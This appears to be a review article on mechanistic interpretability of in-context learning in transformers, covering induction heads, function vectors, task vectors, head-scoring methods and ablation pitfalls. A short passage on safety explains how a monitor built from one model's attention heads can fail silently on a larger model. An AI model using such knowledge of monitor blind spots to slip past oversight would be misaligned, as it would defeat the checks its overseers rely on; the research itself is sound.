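# Causal validity and generalisation of mechanistic studies of in-context learning in transformers

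## In-context learning, attention heads and the claims that mechanistic studies make

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's use of earlier material in its prompt to do better on what follows, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers noticed it in OpenAI's GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions or do arithmetic after a few examples in the prompt. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out which internal computations produce such abilities. Much of the work on ICL concerns attention heads, small components that may number in the hundreds or thousands in a single model.

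Two prompts serve as examples from here on. One is a bare repeated pattern, in which A and B stand for any two words:

> A B … A

A model that uses its context will continue with B. The other shows a task:

> Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:

Here the right continuation is Cairo. Both are cases of ICL, but B appears in the prompt, so the model can copy it (an extractive task). Because Cairo does not appear there, the model must already have the fact in its weights, and the examples only indicate which fact about Egypt is needed (an abstractive task).

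Researchers use the term "in-context learning" loosely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish a narrow sense, in which a model learns a specific task from a few examples, from a broad one, in which later words of a text are easier to predict than early ones. A mechanism could matter a lot for one and little for the other.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

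The models in question are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it starts by turning each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the stream. For one position, after layer $\ell$:

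$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

The $a_{\ell j}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms each position's vector separately. After the top layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

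This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers read from and write to, but that does no processing itself. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless some component cancels it. Each head adds its own term to the sum, so it is also meaningful to speak of one head's contribution. The final output is harder to divide into separate contributions because later layers respond nonlinearly to what earlier layers wrote, and changing one term therefore changes many of the terms after it.

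GPT-2 small, which these studies often use, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Attention heads attract so much interest because only they move information between positions. "Athens" can therefore affect the prediction of "Cairo" only if one head, or several in sequence, carries information from its position to the last one.

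### What one attention head does

An attention head has two separable functions. It determines which positions to take information from, and what information to carry over and in what form.

For the first job, the head computes from the stream a query vector $q_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including it. Where query and key match well, the attention weight is high:

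$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the head's vectors, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. To "attend" to a position means no more than to give it a large weight. For the second job, the head multiplies the stream vector $x_j$ at each position by a value matrix $W_V$, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ before adding it to the stream at position $i$:

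$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_V x_j$$

One set of weights determines where a head attends and another determines what it writes, so a plot of its attention shows only half of what it does. A head could attend only to B and still write something that doesn't affect whether the model predicts B.

Anyone who wants to switch off a single attention head has to do so before the layer's output projection, which mixes the heads' results. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's twelve heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these end to end into a row of 768 and multiplies the row by one large matrix, the output projection. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this is mathematically the same as cutting the matrix into twelve blocks, applying each head's own block to its result, and adding up. Any single number in the layer's output may therefore contain something from all twelve heads.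 Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that made the deletion after the projection, and so removed an arbitrary slice of all the heads' combined output instead of one head's contribution.

### The induction circuit, step by step

The best-known explanation of ICL involves two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a two-layer model without MLPs. On the prompt "A B … A", the heads work as follows.

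1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends to the position just before, which holds A. It copies information about A into the stream at B's position. That stream now carries two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A computes its query from the current token, A.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote. The key at B's position therefore encodes A, and the query matches it. Attention lands on B. (Keys made from the tokens themselves would have sent it to the first A, which is no help.)
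4. The induction head's value and output matrices copy B into the stream at the second A, in a form that raises the logit of B.

One attention layer is not enough because of the shift by one position at step 1. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A initially share no information, so an earlier step has to link them. A model with one attention layer can still raise the probability of tokens that occurred before, but it cannot tell which of them followed an A.

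The four steps do not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues checked this by feeding the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. Ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless on such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues later used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

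This definition specifies the head's behaviour but not the circuit that produces it. Olsson and colleagues chose it because analysing weights directly becomes much harder once a model has MLPs. However, Elhage and colleagues mention that a second algorithm can produce the same behaviour in models whose residual stream contains explicit position information, so a head may meet the definition without being part of the circuit described above.

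The capitals prompt ends in a colon. Earlier colons came before Athens and Beijing, so a strictly literal induction head would promote those two answers, both of which are wrong. Olsson and colleagues were aware of the gap between copying and the richer kinds of ICL. They hypothesised that larger models contain a "fuzzy" version of the circuit, which matches tokens that are similar in some respect and completes the pattern with something similar to what followed.

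### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a different account, which starts from tasks like the capitals one. On their view, a small set of heads reads the examples and writes into the stream a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital", which they call a function vector (FV). To obtain one, they average each selected head's output over many prompts that show the task, then sum the averages. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they selected 10 of the 448 heads because inserting those heads' average outputs helped restore the right answer on prompts with scrambled examples.

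An FV is supposed to work without any examples in the prompt. Given "When you think of Netherlands,", GPT-J continues with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the country-capital vector added to its residual stream, it continues with Amsterdam. Across six tasks, adding the matching FV raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts with no examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the vector near the top of the model has far less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers the task and later layers carry it out. Todd and colleagues do not present FVs as a complete account of ICL.

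### Three claims in one

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may be the source of ICL in general, in transformers large and small. Their thesis combines three claims, as do most studies in this area in some form. The behavioural claim is that certain heads do a certain thing, such as attending to the token after an earlier match. The causal claim is that this behaviour gives the model its ICL. The generality claim is that the same holds in other models. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most ICL as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large models. Later citations do not always include these ratings.

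The behavioural claim is the easiest to support. It requires suitable inputs, a record of where the head attends and what it writes, and a score that summarises that record. However, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how strongly heads attend to the preceding token and noted that this attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that attending to the preceding token is the head's function.

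Observation is not enough to establish the causal claim; the researcher has to change the head's output, keep the prompt the same, and see what happens to the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier work in which attention patterns turned out to be an unreliable guide to what a model's decision depends on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask that the components be necessary, sufficient and specific. For the capitals prompt, removing the heads should stop the model from answering "Cairo", keeping them while disabling the rest should preserve much of its ability to give that answer, and the damage from removing them should not extend to its other abilities.

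*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how much a head's attention behaviour can differ from its causal effect. In each of several models, the study took the five heads with the strongest induction-style attention and replaced their outputs with averages. The resulting loss of induction capability ranged from 3.6% of the measured gain in GPT-2-large to 63.7% in another model. The low figure need not mean that the five heads do nothing in the intact model, because other heads may compensate when they are removed, which is the study's own interpretation. But nobody could have predicted either figure from the attention patterns.

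Causal evidence also varies in strength. Huang ranks claims from correlation up to a full account of a head's mechanistic role, and places an effect that replicates on new data and exceeds that of comparable heads only in the middle of the scale. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a head can pass some causal tests and fail others. In the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, removing one set of heads damaged arithmetic on clock times, and restoring the leading head's original output repaired most of the damage caused by removing that head. But copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not make the model add, so the head mattered for the task but did not carry a transferable instruction to add.

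Showing that a finding generalises to other models requires a different kind of evidence, which a more convincing experiment on the same model cannot supply. Trott treats this as a problem of samples and populations, since researchers examine one or a few models, each with a particular architecture, starting weights and training data, and then draw conclusions about models they did not examine. Those conclusions cannot identify heads by number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. "Layer 3, head 1" in one model has no special relation to layer 3, head 1 in another, even if the models differ only in their random starting weights. A description of a head might still generalise in any of four ways: some head in the other model performs the same function, sits at a similar relative depth, forms at a similar point in training, or depends on the same kind of component. Trott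 considers induction heads a promising candidate on all four counts.

The same types of attention head can recur across models but differ in importance. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector (FV) heads in 12 models and found that their relative importance shifts with model size. It is also easy to assume, without noticing, that a finding generalises. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, states as a key finding that many circuits are universal across model sizes and training runs, but it cites a paper by Elhage and colleagues that examined attention-only models of at most two layers and left larger models for later work.

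### Why safety work depends on generality

ICL interests safety researchers partly because it makes models harder to predict. Olsson and colleagues observe that a model's behaviour after a long context is hard to anticipate, because the context can change what the model does without changing its weights. Barez and colleagues describe two ways that understanding the mechanism might help. Monitoring means reading a model's internal activations for signs of trouble, and steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to shift behaviour, much as one adds an FV.

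Detailed causal studies mostly concern models that are smaller than, and different from, the ones people actually use. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-grained circuit analysis can require more computation than is practical for the largest systems, so some extrapolation is hard to avoid. They distinguish two hypotheses about how well findings will carry over. Under strong universality, models converge on the same internal representations, and findings and tools may transfer fairly directly. If models converge only on similar algorithms (weak universality), even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to the next. They consider the evidence for strong universality thin.

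Suppose a developer identifies the attention heads that a small model uses to learn a harmful task from examples in a prompt, then builds a monitor for the corresponding heads in a larger model. If the larger model uses different heads for this, the monitor will raise no alert, just as it would if there were no harm to detect. Barez and colleagues make the same point about steering vectors, which raise no error when they stop working.

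## Measuring in-context learning and scoring attention heads

To identify which attention heads produce ICL, researchers must decide how to measure ICL and how to select the heads to test. Most studies use one of two outcome measures and one of two head scores, and these choices can change the result.

### Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy

The token-loss difference measures ICL in the broad sense. A model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that token beforehand, so a better prediction has a lower loss. The measure averages the loss at the 50th token over many texts and subtracts the average loss at the 500th:

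$$\text{TLD} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A positive token-loss difference means the model predicts better late in a text than early. Olsson and colleagues call this measure the "in-context learning score" and subtract in the opposite order, so their score becomes more negative as ICL improves. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign. They also proposed the name "token-loss difference", because most researchers use "ICL" to mean few-shot learning.

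The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens is somewhat arbitrary. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and type, and the 500th is close to the end of the 512-token excerpts that Olsson and colleagues used. The loss at a single position can also be noisy, so *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) averages it over tokens 40 to 60 and 490 to 510 instead.

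A more serious weakness is that the measure is a difference between two losses, so a change in either one can alter it. Olsson and colleagues found a value of about 0.4 in nearly all their fully trained models, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. (A difference of 0.4 means that the later token gets roughly one and a half times the probability.) The largest models are far better at predicting text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the early position used in the measure. Kapl and colleagues tested a "looped" model, which runs one block of layers twice. Its loss fell further between the early and late positions than an ordinary model's did, yet its predictions were still worse at the end of the text. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads other than induction heads from small models, the measured amount of ICL usually went up. They suggest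 that removing the heads made the models worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for the context to help with.

Few-shot accuracy measures the narrow sense of ICL. Yin and Steinhardt give the model ten worked examples and one new question per prompt, then measure the share of questions it answers correctly over 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. Accuracy must be compared with a baseline, because a model can score well on a two-label task by always giving the more common label. Todd and colleagues therefore dropped tasks on which a model with ten examples did no better than this baseline. They also score only the first token of a longer answer, so "San" could count as correct for both San José and San Salvador.

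A model can improve on one measure and stay where it was on the other. The figures here are invented:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference | Capitals right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Model that copies better | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 40 |
| Model that infers tasks better | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 70 |

Suppose a news report mentions a Dr Marchetti near the start and again near the end. The second model has become good at predicting "Marchetti" after the later "Dr", which lowers its loss at late positions but doesn't help it answer "Cairo" when given "Egypt". The third model is much better at working out a task from examples, but its average loss hardly changes because ordinary documents rarely contain lists of worked examples.

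Something similar happens in real models. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model, excluding from the training loss every token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier repeated pair. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. The model's token-loss difference worsened during training, but its five-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks ended at 19.5%, against 20.6% for a normally trained model. They conclude that the usual measure mainly reflects copying, and propose computing it only on texts where copying could supply neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On those texts, the normally trained model no longer shows the sudden early jump that Olsson and colleagues interpreted as the emergence of ICL. Yin and Steinhardt found that the choice of measure also changes which heads seem to matter.

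### Extractive and abstractive tasks

Few-shot accuracy also depends on whether the tasks are extractive or abstractive. An extractive task can demand more than continuing a repeated pattern:

> horse, plum, goat: plum; crow, otter, lemon:

Here the answer is lemon, which the model can copy once it has identified the task as picking the fruit. Todd and colleagues include several such tasks, along with choosing the first or last item of a list and finding the person, place or organisation named in a sentence. Their abstractive tasks include antonyms, translation, past tenses and capitals.

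The boundary between abstractive and extractive tasks is not always clear. Todd and colleagues class sentiment analysis as abstractive, since a film review need not contain the word "negative". But with ten examples and two possible labels, "negative" will almost certainly appear among the examples, and a model may copy it from there. To measure the effect, Şahin and colleagues rebuilt the prompts for 34 abstractive tasks so that no example shared its answer with the question. The normally trained model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. Its accuracy on word translation, where answers seldom repeat, stayed at 4.3%, while its accuracy on tasks involving whole sentences fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

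That last drop probably overstates the amount of copying. If a task has only two labels, removing the examples that share the right answer leaves only examples with the wrong label, and even a model that can do the task might output that label. An average over "abstractive" tasks can still reflect a lot of copying, so a study that uses it to separate copying from other kinds of ICL should report how often the right answer was already in the prompt.

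### Prefix matching and copying

For induction heads, the standard score puts a number on prefix matching. The researcher samples $s$ random tokens, repeats them, and records the head's attention during the second pass. In the form that Şahin and colleagues use, where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

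Take four tokens, the last of which the second pass leaves for the model to predict:

> lamp river seven quick lamp river seven

At the second "lamp" (position 5), an induction head should attend to the first "river" (position 2), which followed the first "lamp". At the second "river" it should attend to the first "seven", and at the second "seven" to the first "quick". If a head gives these three attended tokens weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its score is their mean, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would give them 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, for a score of 0.17. If the repeated sequence had 50 tokens instead of four, an even spread would score only about 0.014, so longer sequences separate the heads better.

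The random-token test varies between papers. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times and average over 10 sequences, while Yin and Steinhardt repeat 50 tokens once and average over 1,000. Small details can affect the scores. Olsson and colleagues put a special start marker before the sequence because, without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores on the random tokens.

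They use a separate copying score for the other half of their definition of an induction head, which is that it raises the logit of the attended token. They run the model on 25 random tokens, convert the head's output directly into logits, skipping the later layers, and keep only the increases relative to the mean. Then they compute how much of the total increase goes to the attended token. The score runs from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended one. It would miss a head that promotes copying through the later layers.

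Many studies use the attention score alone and call the highest-scoring heads induction heads. This method also picks out heads that do the opposite of copying. Among the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Şahin and colleagues' normally trained model, two lowered the probability of the correct token. In the model they trained with less incentive to copy, six of the top ten did. Olsson and colleagues had already noticed a few such heads in their models with more than 16 layers, and these heads don't meet their definition of induction heads.

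### How to extract a function vector

The score for FV heads comes from an experiment that Todd and colleagues designed to find which heads carry information about the task.

1. For each task, they collect 100 clean prompts with ten correct examples each, and average every head's output at the last token. The result, $\bar a$, is the head's typical output when the model is doing that task. They use only prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first.
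2. They corrupt other prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer show a consistent relationship.
3. They run the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average for the task, and record the change in the probability of the right answer $y$. This change is the head's indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

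4. They repeat this for every head on 25 corrupted prompts per task, then average each head's effects within each task and across tasks.
5. They select the heads with the highest averages. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

For a worked case with invented numbers, take this corrupted prompt:

> Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:

Suppose the model gives Cairo a probability of 0.05. Replacing one head's output with its average output for the capitals task raises the probability to 0.17, so the head's indirect effect is 0.12. If the head's mean effect is 0.10 over all the capitals prompts and 0.02 over the prompts of a past-tense task, its average over the two tasks is 0.06.

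The last average, taken over tasks, favours heads that contribute to many tasks. Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks for GPT-J, so a head that added 0.18 on one task and nothing on the others would score 0.01, below a head that added 0.02 on every task. The ranking also used only abstractive tasks, so it could miss heads that matter mainly for picking an answer out of the prompt.

For GPT-J, they kept ten heads because adding more brought little gain on most tasks. These heads lie mostly in the early and middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. This resembles prefix matching, though not all ten heads show the same pattern on other repeated text.

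### What function vectors do

Todd and colleagues test a vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, without and with the vector. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX come from the research group EleutherAI, and Llama 2 comes from Meta.

| Model | Heads in the vector | Shuffled examples | No examples |
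|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 10 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 50 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 100 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

The test without examples is harder than the one with shuffled examples, because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer wanted. For example, "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens" at least suggests that a capital comes next. GPT-J answered 39.1% of questions correctly on shuffled prompts without the vector, so the vector had less to add.

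All these percentages cover only questions that the model could answer with ten correct examples, so they measure how much of its existing few-shot ability the vector restores. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with ten examples, a vector that restores 57.5% of those gives 46 right answers, plus any the model gets right among the other 20. Todd and colleagues also ran GPT-J on the unfiltered questions and found very similar effects, with slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks.

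The average hides large differences between tasks. For GPT-J without examples, the vector gave 83.2% on capitals but only 19.7% on past tenses, and it had little effect on a few other tasks, including synonyms and sentiment. It also worked in other prompt formats, but less consistently.

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector simply makes a certain set of words more likely, such as the names of capitals. The capitals vector, when converted directly into token probabilities, favours Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words to the same degree as the real ones. The substitute reached 58.1% on capitals, a large part of the real vector's effect, but only 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the real vector.

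Antonyms also rule out a simpler mechanism, in which the vector is a fixed step from one word's representation to another's. If adding $v$ turned the representation of "big" into that of "small" and vice versa, adding it twice would give back the original, so $v$ would have to be zero. The antonym vector works in both directions, so later layers must process it differently depending on the word.

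Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test with shuffled examples in their 12 models and added a control that sums the outputs of randomly chosen heads. The function vector recovered most of the accuracy that the models reach with correct examples, except in EleutherAI's Pythia 2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suspect this is because its attention heads are small.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a similar effect without selecting any heads. They give the model some examples followed by a dummy question:

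> Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →

They take the whole residual stream at the final arrow in an intermediate layer and call it the task vector. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and, at the same layer, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with that vector. The dummy question keeps information about corn out of the vector, and the second prompt contains no examples for the model to attend to. If the model outputs "Yellow", the information about the task must have come from the vector.

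Across 18 tasks and seven models, this method kept about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while the bare question reached only 10 to 20%. The vector can also override examples in the prompt. When the examples put verbs into the past tense but the inserted vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the output followed the vector's task just under 80% of the time.

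Todd and colleagues had much less success with whole states. Adding a layer's average state to the residual stream raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples only from 5.5% to 9.5%. This doesn't conflict with the results of Hendel and colleagues, who replaced the stream instead of adding to it and searched for the best layer in each model. The task vector shows that information about the task is present at a certain position and depth, but it doesn't identify the attention heads that put it there, because the residual stream at that point contains the output of every earlier layer. Hendel and colleagues also studied only simple tasks with one-token answers.

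### What the two head scores can and cannot show

The prefix-matching score only measures where a head attends on artificial text, so it cannot show that the model needs the head. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Induction scores rose, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Among their largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on a set of tasks from Todd and colleagues.

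The FV score measures the result of an intervention, so a high value is causal evidence that putting the head's average output into a corrupted prompt made the right answer more likely. It doesn't show that the model would fail without the head. The score also depends on the tasks, the prompt format and the way the prompts are corrupted, and researchers who select heads on certain tasks and then test them on the same ones will tend to get inflated results. Yin and Steinhardt guarded against this by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. The FV score also takes far more compute than the prefix-matching score. A few passes through the model give prefix-matching scores for every head, whereas FV scores for GPT-J's 448 heads, using 18 tasks and 25 prompts per task, require more than 200,000 separate interventions.

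Both scores are continuous, and most studies use them to classify heads by taking the top 2%. Yin and Steinhardt adopted this cut-off from Todd and colleagues, whose ten heads in GPT-J make up about 2% of the total, to separate the meaningful heads from the many that do neither job. The cut-off always selects some heads, however low their scores. Yin and Steinhardt found very low FV scores in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the cut-off still selects about 20 "FV heads" in it, as it does in a Pythia model of the same size.

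A 2% cut-off can also select too few heads. In Şahin and colleagues' normal model, 12 of the 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, while only one did in the model with less incentive to copy. The cut-off would select two or three heads from each model.

Studies even differ in what they mean by the top 2% of heads. Sabry and Belz take the top 2% of each layer instead of the whole model. Their largest model has 30 layers of 24 heads, so 2% of a layer is less than half a head. If they round up to one head per layer, they select 30 heads, including some from layers where no head does much induction. Taking 2% of the whole model would select about 14.

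A sharp cut-off makes induction heads and function vector (FV) heads look more separate than they are. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and FV scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15%. Yet in most of the models the typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score. Removing the "induction heads" from such a model therefore also removes heads with fairly high FV scores.

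## What removing an attention head shows

Neither of the two head scores shows that a model needs the heads it picks out. The direct test is ablation, which means switching a head off and measuring how much worse the model does. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a measure of success $s$, such as the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Run the model on the prompts and record the measure.
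3. Run it again on the same prompts, but replace the head's output $a$ with some other vector $r$. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered residual stream.
4. Subtract the second result from the first and average over the prompts $x$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,s(x) - s(x;\; a := r)\,\right]$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model did worse without the head. If a model gives Cairo a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 after the ablation, the effect on that prompt is $\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.45 = 0.29$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

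### What to put in the head's place

Later layers will process whatever stands in for the head's output, even if it is a row of zeros. There are four common choices:

| Ablation | Replacement $r$ | What the result measures | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The loss when the head adds nothing to the stream | Often large, since the head may never output anything close to zero |
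| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')]$, the head's average output over a set of prompts | The loss when the head's output no longer varies with the prompt | Usually smaller, but the average may be a vector the head never produces |
| Resample | $a(x')$, the head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt | The loss when the head's output belongs to a different prompt | The vector is normal, but it may conflict with the rest of the stream |
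| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage | The smallest loss possible when the head carries no information about the prompt | May be abnormal, but disturbs the model's predictions as little as a constant can |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can do damage. The replacement deletes information the head carried about the prompt, and the effect of this loss is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a head carries the country's name to the end of the capitals prompt. If the replacement comes from a prompt about Peru, the model may answer Lima. The measured damage then includes the effect of the wrong country as well as the loss of the right one.

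Their own method, optimal ablation, keeps spoofing to a minimum:

$$a^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,L(x;\; a := r)\,\right]$$

Here $L$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's. By definition, no constant vector does less damage on average than $a^*$. Drawing a vector at random, independently of the prompt, can't do better on average either, because every possible draw does at least as much average damage as $a^*$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the vector by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

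Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage from the other three methods came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

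The methods' rankings of components are more consistent than their estimates of how much each component matters. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from a more careful method, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The correlation with this reference ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and only 0.590 for zero ablation.

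The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts go into the average, especially for FV heads, because function vectors are built from such averages. If a researcher replaces an FV head's output with its average over prompts from a country-capital task, the instruction to give the capital stays in the residual stream, and the ablation may show no effect even if the model depends on the head. Using an average over ordinary text instead would remove most of that instruction. Optimal ablation has the same weakness when the researcher fits the constant to prompts from a single task.

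Olsson and colleagues used another variant, which they call pattern-preserving ablation. They record where every head attends in a normal run, then remove one head while forcing all the others to attend where they did before. The result leaves out the removed head's influence on where later heads attend but includes the other effects of its output. In the induction circuit, the induction head would still attend to B after the previous-token head was removed, so the previous-token head could look unimportant.

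### The argument for ablation

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* defends head ablation as the strongest available way to validate a mechanistic explanation. It argues that if removing a head makes performance worse, the head must have been contributing to it. Attention plots and gradient-based scores can't establish this because they don't remove anything.

The prompt and the weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output must come from the replacement. This doesn't show that the head was contributing to the task, because the replacement itself could have caused the harm, as it caused much of the damage that Li and Janson measured. The review acknowledges this problem, and also that importance rankings can change with the performance measure.

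Some heads are also so basic to the model that removing them damages almost everything it does. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on continuing sequences such as the days of the week. The five heads selected for their attention pattern were all in the first layer. Removing them cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero, but removing five other heads from that layer, chosen at random, lowered it by 57.5 percentage points on average. Without the random comparison, the drop to zero would have looked like excellent evidence for a sequence-continuing circuit.

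### Huang's controlled test on GPT-2 small

Huang examined what it takes for a single-head ablation to support a causal claim. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four common words:

> w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3

Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on prompts where the right answer is the fourth word. Huang used 100 prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to test them.

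Huang compared the faulty code described earlier with a correct version. Both use a hook, a piece of code that intercepts and changes an activation, but the faulty hook acts after the output projection and the correct one acts before it. Across the 144 heads, the two versions' results had a correlation of 0.057, so the faulty version gave almost no information about a head's real effect. The two lists of top five heads had no head in common. The error is hard to notice because the faulty code runs normally and produces a plausible ranking. Huang's code includes tests that the hook zeroes exactly the requested slice and that removing the hook restores the original output.

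#### Floors and ceilings

The second finding is that accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and near 100% it falls only if the ablation changes which word the model ranks first. On the copying task, the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. That probability could drop a long way before another word overtook the right one. Log-probability registers such a drop, so Huang used it to select and test the heads.

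Xu found two cases in larger models where measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect of removing heads. In OLMoE, a relative of OLMo, removing one group of heads left accuracy on a names task almost unchanged but reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. In OLMo, removing heads selected for a task with dates lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and the right answer's lead by about 2 logits.

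Expressing a loss as a percentage can also hide a low starting accuracy. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a 100% loss of induction in Pythia 410M after removing eleven heads. Accuracy fell from 3.7% to zero, so the model showed little induction ability even before the heads were removed.

#### Held-out prompts and matched controls

A researcher who tests 144 heads and keeps the best five will pick some of them partly by luck, and their effects will look too large on the prompts used for the selection, so Huang measured the effects again on held-out prompts. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the prompts (rank correlation 0.974). On the held-out half, removing one of the selected heads reduced the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which lowers its probability by about a third.

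To find out whether any heads would do as much damage, Huang made 1,000 random draws of five heads from the whole model. Another 1,000 draws took the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, but never a selected head. None of the 2,000 draws matched the selected heads. Huang also ran the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
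|---|---|---|
| Correlation between wrong and correct hook | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy on copying / on addition | 99.5% / 0% | 90.0% / 0% |
| Held-out effect of the selected heads (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Average of the random draws | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Average of the layer-matched draws | 0.051 | 0.054 |
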